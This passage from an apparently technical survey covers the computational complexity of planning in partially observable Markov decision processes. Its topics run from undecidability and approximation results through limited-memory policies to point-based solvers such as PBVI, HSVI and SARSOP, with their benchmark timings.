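| Discounted total reward | +1 or −1 on stopping | Undecidable | Yes |

Discounting multiplies a reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The reward for a long word is therefore very small, even if the automaton is almost certain to accept it, so no fixed positive threshold corresponds to an acceptance probability of 1/2. A threshold of zero avoids this problem. The agent gets an extra action, "stop", which ends the process and gives a reward of +1 in the accepting state and −1 in any other state. If the agent stops after a word of length t with acceptance probability p, its expected reward is γ^t(2p − 1). Since γ^t is positive,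 this is above 0 exactly when p is above 1/2. An agent that never stops gets 0, so some policy has an expected reward above 0 exactly when some word has an acceptance probability above 1/2.

Infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs inherit all these results, because a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent.

### Why discounting allows approximation

If no reward is larger than 1 in size, everything the agent earns after the first n steps adds up to at most

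γ^n + γ^(n+1) + γ^(n+2) + … = γ^n / (1 − γ).

A planner can therefore solve a problem with horizon n and ignore all later steps. With γ = 0.95 and a permitted error of 0.1, n must satisfy 20 · 0.95^n ≤ 0.1, so 104 steps are enough. Reducing the permitted error to 0.001 raises this to 194 steps. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.1, the planner needs 688 steps.

These figures bound the error in the optimal value. A policy that is optimal for the shortened problem can fall short of the best by twice as much, since the ignored rewards may be low for this policy and high for another. Guaranteeing a policy within 0.1 of the best takes 117 steps at γ = 0.95. The finite problem may still be too large to solve by exhaustive search. With three actions and two observations, as in the tiger problem, the depth-first walk for 104 steps would visit about 10^80 histories.

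Truncation cannot always decide whether the best discounted reward exceeds K. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, note that an algorithm can confirm every "yes" answer to this question. It computes closer and closer approximations until one proves that the best reward exceeds K. If the best reward is exactly K, however, every approximation leaves an interval around K, and the algorithm never stops. This happens in the encoding above whenever the counter machine runs forever, because the best policy then never stops and earns exactly K = 0.

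No algorithm can estimate the probability of reaching a goal with a guaranteed error smaller than 1/2 for all POMDPs, and always answering "1/2" already guarantees an error of at most 1/2. This is because running several copies of the coin-flipping automaton and taking a majority vote pushes the two cases, 0.99 and 0.01, as close to 1 and 0 as desired.

*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) observes that for every POMDP and every permitted error, there is a number of steps k within which some policy can do almost as well as any policy without a time limit. Under discounting, a formula gives k. The obstacle is computing a sufficient k when the objective is to reach a goal. No algorithm can do this for every POMDP, because the depth-first walk to that depth would then approximate the value, which no algorithm can do in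 general.

A game from Fijalkow's 2017 paper shows how large k can become. It has five states: start, left, right, goal and dead end. The agent cannot see which state it is in and has two actions, "check" and "wait".

- From the start, "check" leads to left or right with probability 1/2 each, and "wait" does nothing.
- From left, "check" leads to the goal. "Wait" keeps the process in left with probability x and otherwise returns it to the start.
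- From right, "check" leads to the dead end. "Wait" keeps the process in right with probability 1 − x and otherwise returns it to the start.

If x is at most 1/2, waiting never makes left more likely than right, and the best probability of reaching the goal is 1/2. If x is larger, n waits after a check raise the odds of left against right to (x/(1 − x))^n. The agent can then bring its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough before every check. The best value therefore jumps from 1/2 to 1 when x exceeds 1/2.

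At x = 0.51, the agent must wait 115 times to bring the odds to 99 to 1. By then the process is almost always back at the start, and only about one round in 10^34 ends in the goal or the dead end. Without discounting, delay doesn't reduce the reward, so the agent can play that many rounds. At γ = 0.95, a reward that far away is worth almost nothing, and a small change in x changes the best value only slightly.

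Fijalkow also uses the game to amplify small differences. Instead of each "wait", the agent chooses a word for an automaton to read, and x becomes the probability that the automaton accepts it. If any word has an acceptance probability even slightly above 1/2, the value of the game is 1. Otherwise it is at most 1/2. A good approximation of the value would therefore determine whether such a word exists.

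Avoiding bad states forever is easier to approximate than reaching good ones. Madani and colleagues proved that exact questions about avoidance are undecidable too, but Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues report that algorithms can approximate the highest probability of avoidance in every POMDP. If an agent starting from a given state can't be sure of staying safe, every policy has at least some fixed risk of failing within some fixed number of steps, and a finite search can detect that risk. In the five-state game, by contrast, the agent can wait as long as it likes without losing anything.

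### Asking only for certainty

The undecidability proofs depend on exact probabilities that accumulate over unlimited time. One way to avoid undecidability is to ask only whether some policy reaches the goal with probability exactly 1. A planner can answer this by ignoring the probabilities and tracking only the set of states that are still possible. There are at most 2^|S| − 1 such sets, so the task reduces to planning in a finite, though exponentially large, MDP. According to *Revealing POMDPs* (2025), the problem is EXP-complete.

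In the five-state game, the answer is "no" for every x strictly between 0 and 1, because the process may be in right whenever the agent checks for the second time. If the question is instead whether policies can come arbitrarily close to probability 1, the answer changes at x = 1/2. The sets of possible states are the same on both sides of that point, so they aren't enough to determine the answer. This version of the question is undecidable.

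Requiring certainty also no longer guarantees decidability when the objective is more demanding than reaching a goal once. In *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, Chatterjee and Chmelík studied whether a policy can achieve a long-run average reward of 1 with certainty when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This problem is undecidable in general and EXP-complete for finite-memory policies. If the required average is below 1, it is undecidable even for finite-memory policies.

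### States that reveal themselves

Another approach restricts how long the agent can remain uncertain. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies POMDPs in which the agent repeatedly learns the exact state. In a strongly revealing POMDP, every possible transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. In the ordinary tiger problem, listening makes the agent more confident but never certain. The paper gives a version in which listening occasionally reveals the tiger's exact position, so an agent that keeps listening eventually knows which door is safe.

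Parity objectives are a general format for requirements on infinite behaviour, such as "visit the charging station infinitely often and the stairs only finitely often". Each state gets a number, and the largest number that occurs infinitely often must be even. Deciding whether a policy can meet such an objective with certainty is undecidable for general POMDPs and EXP-complete for strongly revealing ones. In the strongly revealing case, tracking the set of possible states is enough, as it is for reaching a goal.

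The result also provides a partial test for any POMDP. Adding a small chance of revelation to every transition makes the model strongly revealing and can only help the agent. If no policy succeeds with certainty in the modified model, none does in the original, but the original may have no such policy even when the modified model does.

Belly and colleagues also defined a weaker condition, under which the agent learns the state infinitely often with probability 1, but not necessarily after every kind of transition. Under this condition, parity objectives with the numbers 0, 1 and 2 remain decidable, but those with 1, 2 and 3 are undecidable. The undecidability proof uses a probabilistic automaton that runs in rounds, each starting from a visible state. In each round, the agent feeds the automaton a word and then ends the round, reaching a good state if the automaton accepts and a bad one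 otherwise. The objective is to visit the good state infinitely often and the bad state only finitely often.

If some words have acceptance probabilities arbitrarily close to 1, the agent can choose better words as the rounds go on, so that round n fails with probability at most 1/2^n. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. If the acceptance probabilities stay below some bound less than 1, infinitely many rounds fail. A planner would have to determine which case holds, which is undecidable. Strong revelation rules out this construction because the agent can wait for a signal that the automaton is in an accepting state instead of choosing ever better words. Adding an opponent makes the problem undecidable again, even with strong revelation.

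For strongly revealing POMDPs, algorithms can also approximate values. *Revealing POMDPs* gives an exponential-time algorithm for the best probability of meeting a parity objective. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) proves that approximating the best long-run average reward is EXP-complete. Its algorithm first computes how much reward the agent can get by staying in each region of possible-state sets where it can remain forever. Whenever a signal reveals the state, the agent can commit to such a region, and the algorithm replaces the infinite future there with a single bet of the same value. This reduces the problem to reaching a goal in a revealing POMDP.

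The hardness proof shows that rough approximation is no easier. It reduces from the EXP-hard problem of deciding whether an agent can stay in safe states forever with certainty. The new POMDP gives a reward of 1 per step in safe states and 0 in unsafe states, and the agent can never leave an unsafe state. Each step from a safe state has three equally likely outcomes: the original transition, the same transition with the new state revealed, or a visible return to the start. If the agent can stay safe with certainty, the best long-run average reward is 1. Otherwise, each return to the start brings another risk of failure, so every policy eventually enters an unsafe state and the average is 0. Any algorithm that approximates the best average with a guaranteed error below 1/2 can therefore distinguish the two cases.

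### Hidden information that never grows

Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the resulting observation together determine the next state. Transitions can still be random, and the agent may never learn the state. If it does, it knows the state at every later step. The number of states it considers possible never increases. The tiger problem belongs to this class if opening a door ends the game. So does an MDP with several candidate models and known probabilities for each, because the true model never changes.

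For this class, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal to any desired precision. It explores the tree of beliefs and narrows the gap between an upper and a lower bound on that probability. Exploration alone never closes the gap if the agent can remain among the same sets of possible states forever. If some of those states produce observations with different frequencies, the agent can stay until it knows which group of states it is in with any desired confidence, and the algorithm values each group separately. If the observations don't distinguish the states, only finitely many beliefs can arise, and the algorithm needs to examine only the ways to leave those sets.

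The coin-flipping automata fall outside this class because their observations never show how the coins landed. Rote shows that the Condon–Lipton proof works even if every action leads either to one state with certainty or to two equally likely states. Allowing two possible next states for the same state, action and observation, instead of one, is therefore enough to include such automata and make approximation impossible. Within the class, the algorithm takes triply exponential time, and the paper presenting it gives no matching lower bound.

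## Policies with limited memory, and approximate optimality

An optimal policy for a POMDP may need a separate action for each of exponentially many histories. Designers therefore often limit what the policy can remember or accept a reward somewhat below the best. Over a short horizon, limiting memory lowers the complexity from PSPACE to NP^PP or NP, depending on the limit. Accepting a near-optimal reward does not make the problem easier in general, but it makes the problem much easier when every observation carries some information about the state.

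### Short programs that read the whole history

Mundhenk's *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) covers finite-horizon POMDPs whose policy must have a description of polynomial length. Such a policy can still use the whole observation history. For example, it might be a short program that computes the next action from the history.

Even computing the expected reward of a given small policy is hard. Suppose an agent watches n fair coin flips, uses them as the values of the n variables in a logical formula, and presses a button if the formula is true. Pressing the button gives a reward of 1. The POMDP needs only about 2n states and the policy is a short program, but the policy's expected reward is the fraction of the 2^n possible assignments that satisfy the formula.

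Deciding whether this fraction exceeds 1/2 is a standard complete problem for the class PP, short for probabilistic polynomial time. A problem is in PP if some randomized polynomial-time algorithm answers "yes" with probability above 1/2 exactly when "yes" is correct. The margin can be as small as one assignment in 2^n, so a majority vote over many runs may not reveal the answer. PP contains NP and lies inside PSPACE. Evaluating a small policy is in PP because an algorithm can simulate one random run and answer "yes" with a probability that rises with the reward.

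Mundhenk proved that policy evaluation is PP-complete and that finding the best small policy is NP^PP-complete. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998), describe NP^PP as the class of problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with a PP computation. Here one guesses a policy and checks it by evaluating it. They also introduced E-MAJSAT, a basic complete problem for the class, which is to decide whether some setting of a formula's first k variables makes the formula true for more than half of the settings of the remaining variables.

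NP^PP lies inside PSPACE, so the restriction may lower the complexity, but probably not by much. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* notes that NP^PP contains every level of the polynomial hierarchy. For compactly described MDPs, the same paper shows that limiting the policy's size also gives an NP^PP-complete problem. Limiting the size of the value function, which lists the expected reward from each state, lowers the complexity further, to the second level of the hierarchy.

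### One action per observation

A controller with an explicit list of memory states is easier to evaluate than a short program that reads the history. A controller with m memory states forms a Markov chain with the process. This chain has m · |S| states, so computing the controller's expected reward takes only polynomial time. Finding the best deterministic controller of a given polynomial size is therefore in NP, with the controller itself as the proof. This method doesn't work for short programs because they can distinguish exponentially many histories.

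The smallest such controllers are memoryless policies, which assign one action to each observation. Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic one is NP-complete. Lusena and colleagues present the hardness proof as a process that checks a formula clause by clause:

1. There is one state for each appearance of a variable in a clause. The agent observes which variable it is, but not which clause.
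2. The agent's action gives the variable a value, true or false.
3. If the value satisfies the clause, the process moves to the first variable of the next clause. Otherwise it moves to the next variable of the same clause.
4. The reward is 1 if the process gets through all the clauses and 0 if it runs out of variables in some clause.

A memoryless agent must give a variable the same value wherever it appears, so it can earn 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. In "(x or y) and (not x or not y)", it can set x to true and y to false. The value of x then satisfies the first clause. In the second clause, the process checks x, which does not satisfy the clause, and then y, which does.

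An agent with memory could easily earn 1 in this process for any formula. The process is deterministic, so the agent could count its steps and call x true in the first clause and false in the second. The problem is hard only because the policy must be memoryless. Without memory, the agent is like several copies that must all follow one map.

A little memory can greatly increase the reward. In McCallum's maze, a standard test problem, an optimal policy needs only one bit of memory. In the tiger problem with T = 4, one sound is never enough to justify opening a door, so the best deterministic memoryless policy listens four times and earns −4. The best history-dependent policy earns 2.42.

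### Randomized controllers

Randomizing can raise the expected reward of an agent with limited memory, but not of one with full memory. Suppose a door opens once the agent has pressed the left button and then the right one. A wrong press does not change the lock, and the agent observes nothing until the door opens. Each press gives a reward of −1 up to and including the first left press, and −2 after that.

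| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Always left, or always right | Infinite |
| Left or right with probability 1/2 each | 6 |
| Left with probability √2 − 1, about 0.41 | 3 + 2√2, about 5.83 |
| Left first, then right | 3 |

If the agent presses left with probability p, the expected cost is 1/p + 2/(1 − p), and p = √2 − 1 minimizes it. The randomized policy flips a new coin before every press, so it is an average over all sequences of presses, including "left, then right". The history-dependent policy always produces that sequence, which no deterministic memoryless policy can do.

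The best p is irrational, although every number in the problem is an integer. This makes it harder to prove membership in NP, because a proof must have finite length and an exact list of probabilities may be infinitely long. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) analysed the simplest case, a "blind" controller that draws its action from the same distribution at every step. Costs are discounted over an infinite horizon. They proved three results about deciding whether such a controller can keep its cost below a threshold.

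The problem is NP-hard, by reduction from the problem of finding a large independent set (a set of nodes with no edges between them) in a graph where every node has three neighbours. The MDP has one state and one action for each node. Each action moves the process to the state for its node, and the agent is penalized whenever it chooses the current node or one of its neighbours. Apart from a constant, the expected penalty is the probability that two independent draws from the controller's distribution give the same node or two neighbours. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the minimum of this probability is 1/α, where α is the size of the largest independent set. The controller achieves this minimum by choosing uniformly at random from an independent set of that size.

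Second, the problem is in PSPACE, because it amounts to deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution, which algorithms can do with polynomial memory.

Third, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether √c₁ + … + √cₙ ≤ d for given integers. The reduction extends the idea of the door. The process starts in one of n states, and state i costs cᵢ per step until the agent happens to choose action i. The lowest possible cost is then a known constant times (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)². Comparing such a sum with d is hard because the two can be very close without being equal, so an algorithm may need to compute a very large number of digits to tell them apart.

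For a deterministic blind controller, by contrast, the planner can try each action once, which takes polynomial time. Randomization improves the controller but makes the best one much harder to find. The hardness results also apply to randomized memoryless policies and larger randomized controllers, because blind controllers are a special case of both.

In 2012, Vlassis and colleagues wrote that the square-root problem was conjectured to lie in P but had not been shown to lie even in NP. The best known upper bound was the fourth level of the counting hierarchy, a series of classes built on PP. The problem would be in NP if NP contained the existential theory of the reals, the class of problems equivalent to asking whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. Whether NP contains this class was still a major open question according to Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues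 (2024) in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*. Both assessments predate the AI-generated proofs of 2026 and may be out of date.

Limiting memory does make infinite-horizon goal problems decidable. For randomized policies with a fixed amount of memory, Asadi and colleagues give the following classification.

| Can some policy reach the goal with probability … | Unlimited memory | Fixed memory |
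|---|---|---|
| exactly 1? | EXP-complete | NP-complete |
| as close to 1 as desired? | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| at least a given number between 0 and 1? | Undecidable | Complete for the existential theory of the reals |

The middle row was the new result. A four-state example shows why it needed a separate proof. An agent that observes nothing can "wait" or "commit". Waiting moves it from the start to a ready state with probability 1/2. Committing leads to the goal from the ready state and to a dead end from the start. If the agent commits with probability ε at each step, it reaches the goal with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is about 0.98 for ε = 0.01. This probability approaches 1 as ε shrinks, but at ε = 0 the agent waits forever and never reaches the goal. No single policy can therefore prove that the goal is reachable with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The proof instead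 uses a family of policies, described by a short list that gives each action a rank k. For each ε, the agent plays an action of rank k with probability proportional to ε^k.

### Near-optimal rewards

Lusena and colleagues largely ruled out fast algorithms even for nearly optimal policies, which the hardness of exact planning alone does not do. For POMDPs with non-negative rewards, they define an ε-approximation as a polynomial-time algorithm that always achieves at least 1 − ε times the best reward for a given class of policies. Their results hold for every ε below 1, so unless complexity classes collapse, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even 1% of the best reward.

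| Policy class | Horizon | A polynomial-time approximation exists only if |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Short | P = NP |
| Memoryless, and only as good as the average policy | Short | P = NP |
| Current observation and step number, even if observations carry no information | Short | P = NP |
| History-dependent | Short | P = PSPACE |
| Memoryless | Infinite | P = NP |
| Current observation and step number | Infinite, undiscounted | Never |

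The last row follows from the undecidability proof of Madani and colleagues. The algorithm in the history-dependent row only has to estimate the best reward, because the policy may be too long to write down.

For memoryless policies, the proof changes only the rewards in the clause-by-clause process. Failure gives a reward of 1 and success gives at least 2/(1 − ε), so a policy that meets the guarantee must succeed whenever success is possible. The proof of the result about average policies keeps the original rewards of 0 and 1. Any policy that does at least as well as the average must then earn 1 if the formula is satisfiable.

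For an agent that observes nothing, the earlier reduction draws one of m clauses at random, and an unsatisfiable formula lowers the best reward by as little as 1/m. Lusena and colleagues widen this gap by chaining m² copies of the process and giving a reward of 1 only if the agent passes all of them. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the agent passes each copy with probability at most 1 − 1/m, and all of them with probability at most e^(−m). With ten clauses, the best reward is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and less than 0.00005 if it is not.

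The history-dependent case starts from Shamir's theorem on interactive proofs. For any problem in PSPACE, the theorem gives a game against random coins that the "there is" player can win either almost always or almost never. To preserve this gap, the process must check every clause instead of drawing one at random, since a losing assignment may still satisfy 99 clauses out of 100. But storing the whole assignment would take exponentially many states. The agent must therefore repeat the values during the check, while the process keeps a hidden record of one randomly chosen variable. An agent that changes its answers is caught with probability at least 1/n, where n is the number of variables, and earns nothing from then on.

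Repeating the game removes the benefit of cheating. Over k rounds, the best reward is above k(1 − 2^(−c)) if the player can win and at most k · 2^(−c) + 2n otherwise, where n is the number of variables and c sets the error of the original game. With n = 20, c = 10 and k = 1,000, these bounds are about 999 and 41.

When rewards have no fixed scale, an additive guarantee such as "within 10 of the best reward" is no easier to achieve than a tighter one. A planner could multiply every reward by 1,000, run the algorithm and divide the result by 1,000, which would reduce the error bound from 10 to 0.01.

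Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that exactly optimal policies probably have no compact representation. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) extends this result to approximately optimal policies. Unless the exponential hierarchy collapses, some POMDPs have no near-optimal policy with a description of quasi-polynomial length. Quasi-polynomial means at most 2^((log n)^k) for some constant k, which can grow faster than any polynomial but grows much more slowly than an exponential.

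### When observations are informative

These are worst-case results, and their constructions hide the decisive part of the state from the agent. Golowich and colleagues asked what happens if every observation reveals something. For a belief b, let Ob be the probability distribution of the next observation when the state has distribution b. A POMDP is γ-observable if, for every two beliefs b and b′,

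‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Different beliefs about the state must lead to noticeably different predictions about the observation.

Listening in the tiger problem meets this condition with γ = 0.7. Beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5 that the tiger is on the left differ by 0.8 in this measure. Under these beliefs, the probability of hearing "tiger left" is 0.78 and 0.5 respectively, so the distributions over sounds differ by 0.56 in the same measure, which is 0.7 times as large. But the full tiger problem is not observable, because opening a door gives no information about the tiger's new position. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2.

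For γ-observable POMDPs, Golowich and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best in time

T · (|Ω| · |A|)^(C · log(|S|T/ε) / γ⁴),

where C is a constant and the reward per step lies between 0 and 1. For fixed γ, this is quasi-polynomial. The condition places no restriction on the transitions, which designers often can't change, whereas they may be able to add better sensors.

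The algorithm keeps only a short window of recent actions and observations. For each possible window, it pretends that all states were equally likely when the window began, computes the resulting belief, and works backwards from the last step as in an MDP. This works because observations gradually correct a wrong starting belief. Let D(b‖b′) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the approximate belief b′ is from the true belief b. After an observation, its expected value is

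D(b‖b′) − D(Ob‖Ob′).

The second term is the reduction in divergence, and observability keeps it from being too small. State transitions can't increase the divergence between the two beliefs. Observations bring the beliefs closer on average, though a misleading one can push them apart.

This argument alone gives a window length proportional to 1/error, which can exceed the whole horizon. Golowich and colleagues used a different measure of divergence to prove that the expected difference between the beliefs shrinks exponentially. In the simplified form of their theorem, the difference is at most (1 − γ⁴)^t · |S| in expectation after t steps. The window then needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/error.

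The window length this bound requires is still far from practical. With γ = 1/2 and 100 states, the simplified bound guarantees a difference of at most 0.01 after 143 steps. With two actions and 100 observations (the fewest observations the condition allows for 100 states), there are about 10^329 windows of that length. Beliefs may converge much faster in a particular problem, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

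Exact planning does not become easier under this condition. In Bovy and colleagues' PSPACE-hard problem, the agent sees the true state with probability 1/2 at every step, so γ is at least 1/2. The problem is hard because of rare runs in which the true state is never revealed, and only an approximate planner can ignore those runs.

Golowich and colleagues showed that planning can take nearly exponential time under the weaker condition that each pair of states produces different observations. Suppose four states each produce one of two observations with equal probability: 1 or 2, 3 or 4, 1 or 3, and 2 or 4. Any two of these states are distinguishable, but an even mixture of the first two produces the same distribution of observations as an even mixture of the last two. Full γ-observability also requires at least as many observations as states, which excludes many problems with large state spaces.

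Their lower bounds assume the exponential-time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. Under that hypothesis, no algorithm for γ-observable POMDPs could run in time N^(o(log(N/ε)/γ)), where N = |S| · |A| · |Ω| · T. For constant γ, this would have matched the quasi-polynomial algorithm. The bound no longer holds as stated, but the reduction behind it is still evidence against a polynomial-time algorithm. To give a bound of this form, the reduction must encode a formula with n variables in a POMDP of size about 2^(√n). A polynomial-time planner would then decide satisfiability in time 2^(c√n) for some constant c, far faster than the algorithm that refuted the hypothesis. The result for the weaker condition also still holds if satisfiability takes time at least 2^(n^δ) for some δ > 0.

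### How much memoryless policies lose in practice

In the worst case, a memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best history-dependent one, as the door example shows for deterministic policies. In 2023, Cohen and Parmentier used integer programming to compute memoryless policies for a large set of benchmark POMDPs. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) reports that these policies came within 20% of the optimal POMDP value in 60% of the problems. Some of the lost value may be due to the solver rather than the lack of memory, because the method does not always find the best memoryless policy.

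Van Zuijlen and Antunes's experiments, from December 2025, compare ways of finding memoryless policies but do not measure how much worse these policies are than policies with full memory. Their policies can use the step number as well as the current observation. Their algorithm improves the rule for one step at a time, sweeping forwards and backwards through the horizon. Unlike in an MDP, it can't safely improve all steps at once, because changing the rule at one step alters which states are likely at later steps, and therefore what a later observation implies about the state.

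Each change keeps or raises the expected reward, and the algorithm stops when no change at a single step would raise it, so the result may be only a local optimum. In a random problem with 20 states, two actions, four observations and six steps, the algorithm matched the best of all 16,777,216 policies. With 200 states, 50 actions, 50 observations and 20 steps, it reached a local optimum in 0.7 seconds, while a gradient method took 516 seconds to reach the same one.

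Learning such policies from experience can fail even on very small tasks. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, trained agents to use decision trees as policies, because people can read and check them. A tree tests conditions such as "x is at most 1" before it selects an action. If each test counts as an action and the agent observes only the results so far, a decision tree is exactly a deterministic memoryless policy in a POMDP. Reinforcement learning consistently failed to find the known optimal trees for simple tasks, but it succeeded on tasks where the agent could observe the full state.

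## Point-based solvers for single-agent problems

Point-based solvers plan for a sample of belief states instead of all of them. They find good policies for many POMDPs with hundreds or thousands of states, although the general problem is PSPACE-hard or worse. They work because a plan that is good at one belief is also good at nearby beliefs, and because in many problems the agent reaches only a small part of the belief space.

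### Alpha vectors and exact value iteration

A policy tree has a fixed expected reward in each state. The list of these rewards, one per state, is the tree's alpha vector. In the tiger problem with one step left, the three trees have the following vectors, where the first number applies if the tiger is on the left and the second if it is on the right:

- Listen: (−1, −1)
- Open the right door: (10, −100)
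- Open the left door: (−100, 10)

At a belief b, the tree with vector α has expected reward Σₛ b(s) α(s), which is linear in b. The best expected reward at b is the largest of these values over all trees. Since there are finitely many trees, it is a piecewise linear and convex function of b. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, the best one-step reward is the largest of −1, 110b − 100 and 10 − 110b. Its graph is flat between 0.1 and 0.9 and rises towards both ends. Because the function is convex, an agent that learns which of two beliefs is correct does at least as well, on average, as one that has only the mixture of the two.

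Exact value iteration builds the vectors for t steps from those for t − 1 steps. It chooses a first action a and, for each observation o, one old vector α_o to follow afterwards. The new vector is

α(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) O(a, s′, o) α_o(s′),

where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and γ is the discount factor (1 if there is no discounting). With N old vectors there are |A| · N^|O| ways to make these choices. Each way corresponds to one policy tree, so in the tiger problem the numbers are again 3, 27, 2,187 and 14,348,907.

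Most of these vectors are useless, because at every belief some other vector is at least as good. Checking whether a vector can be discarded requires solving a linear program with a variable for each state and a constraint for each other vector. Pruning reduces the 27 two-step vectors to five, so the next backup produces 3 · 5² = 75 vectors instead of 2,187. But with many observations, even one backup is infeasible. In a problem with five actions and 30 observations, a backup of five vectors produces 5 · 5³⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, before any pruning.

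### Backing up a finite set of beliefs

Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2003), in *Point-based value iteration*, introduced a solver, PBVI, that avoids this growth by fixing a finite set B of beliefs and keeping only the best vector at each. For every belief b in B, a backup does the following:

1. For each action and observation, it computes the next belief and finds the old vector with the highest value there.
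2. For each action, it combines the selected vectors into a new vector, using the formula above.
3. It keeps the new vector with the highest value at b and discards the others.

The number of vectors never exceeds |B|. With N old vectors, a full backup takes time proportional to |S|² · |A| · |O| · N + |S| · |A| · |O| · N · |B|, which is polynomial. Each vector gives a value at beliefs outside B too, because the agent could follow the same plan from any belief. So if the initial values are low enough, the estimate is never above the true optimum.

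In the tiger problem, the belief depends only on how many more "tiger left" than "tiger right" sounds the agent has heard since it last opened a door. Within four steps, the belief can take only seven values, from about 0.005 to 0.995. A point-based backup over these seven beliefs finds the optimal reward of 2.42 from the starting belief and never stores more than seven vectors.

In larger problems B can't include every reachable belief, and the error depends on how far apart its members are. Let δ_B be the largest distance from any belief to the nearest member of B, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, prove that the error from sampling is at most

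(R_max − R_min) · δ_B / (1 − γ)².

To see why, suppose the best vector at some belief b′ is α′, but the solver kept only α, the best vector at a nearby member b of B. Since α is at least as good as α′ at b, the loss at b′ is at most (α′ − α) · (b′ − b). Two vectors differ by at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) in any state, so one backup adds an error of at most that amount times δ_B. Each later backup discounts earlier errors by γ, and summing the discounted errors gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

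The bound is very loose if B has to cover all beliefs. In the tiger problem with γ = 0.95, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would take about 440,000 evenly spaced points. But the bound also holds if B covers only the beliefs the agent can reach, and 17 points are enough to cover those. Once the agent has heard over eight more sounds on one side than on the other, its beliefs are so close to certainty that one point covers all of them for that side.

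PBVI therefore grows B from the initial belief. For each belief in B, it simulates each action for one step and adds the resulting belief that is farthest from B. It then runs more backups and repeats the expansion. Choosing beliefs at random instead works reasonably well on problems with fewer than about 20 states but poorly on problems with more than 100.

### Upper bounds and focused search

PBVI's vectors give a lower bound on the optimal reward, but its theoretical error bound is usually too loose for judging how good the policy is. HSVI (heuristic search value iteration), which Trey Smith and Reid Simmons introduced in 2004, also computes an upper bound. The difference between the two bounds at the initial belief limits how much better any other policy could be than HSVI's.

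An upper bound can start from a simplified problem in which the agent gets extra information. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game that has two equally likely states. Guessing the right state earns a reward of 1. The agent can also wait, which gives it no information and switches the state with probability 0.2. Guessing immediately is optimal and has an expected reward of 0.5. The table shows the bounds for γ = 0.95.

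| Assumption about what the agent sees | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| The current state, from the next step on | γ = 0.95 |
| The state one step late (the "fast informed bound") | 0.8γ = 0.76 |
| The state two steps late (the "tighter informed bound") | 0.68γ² ≈ 0.61 |

Waiting looks better than guessing under all three bounds, so a solver has to improve them by search. Because the value function is convex, the value at a mixture of beliefs is at most the same mixture of their values, so lowering the bound at one belief also lowers it at others.

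HSVI searches one path at a time from the initial belief. At each belief it takes the action with the highest upper bound and the observation that contributes most to the gap at the start. If the action is poor, exploring it lowers its upper bound until another action looks better. The path can end at depth t once the gap there is below ε · γ^(−t), where ε is the permitted gap at the start. The permitted gap grows with depth because discounting shrinks later differences. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, a gap of 1 is acceptable at depth 45. The solver then backs up the beliefs along the path and begins again. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) extends this loop to problems where the reward depends directly on the agent's belief.

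*SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) focuses the search further, on beliefs that an optimal policy would reach. Since the optimal policy is unknown, the solver approximates this set and improves the approximation as it runs. If the upper bound for one action falls below the lower bound for another, the solver deletes all the sampled beliefs that follow the worse action. It then deletes vectors that are not the best near any remaining belief, which speeds up every later backup. To decide how deep to search, it predicts a new belief's value from similar beliefs it has already evaluated. It continues past HSVI's stopping point if the predicted value would raise the lower bound at the initial belief.

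### Benchmark results

Before 2003, exact solvers could handle about a dozen states. Pineau and colleagues introduced Tag, a much larger test problem with 870 states. A robot chases a target through a grid of 29 cells. The robot knows its own position but sees the target only when both are in the same cell, and the target moves away with probability 0.8 at each step. The robot receives a reward of −1 for each move. Trying to tag the target gives a reward of +10 if the target is in the robot's cell and −10 otherwise.

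By 2008, SARSOP could find a good policy for Tag in six seconds. The table shows how long SARSOP and HSVI2, an improved version of HSVI, took to reach a similar reward in Kurniawati and colleagues' tests.

| Problem | States | SARSOP | HSVI2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 870 | 6 s | Not within 2 hours |
| Grasping a block by touch | 1,253 | 8 s | 60 s |
| Underwater navigation | 2,653 | 72 s | 720 s |
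| Following a person at home | 5,408 | 960 s | 2,880 s |
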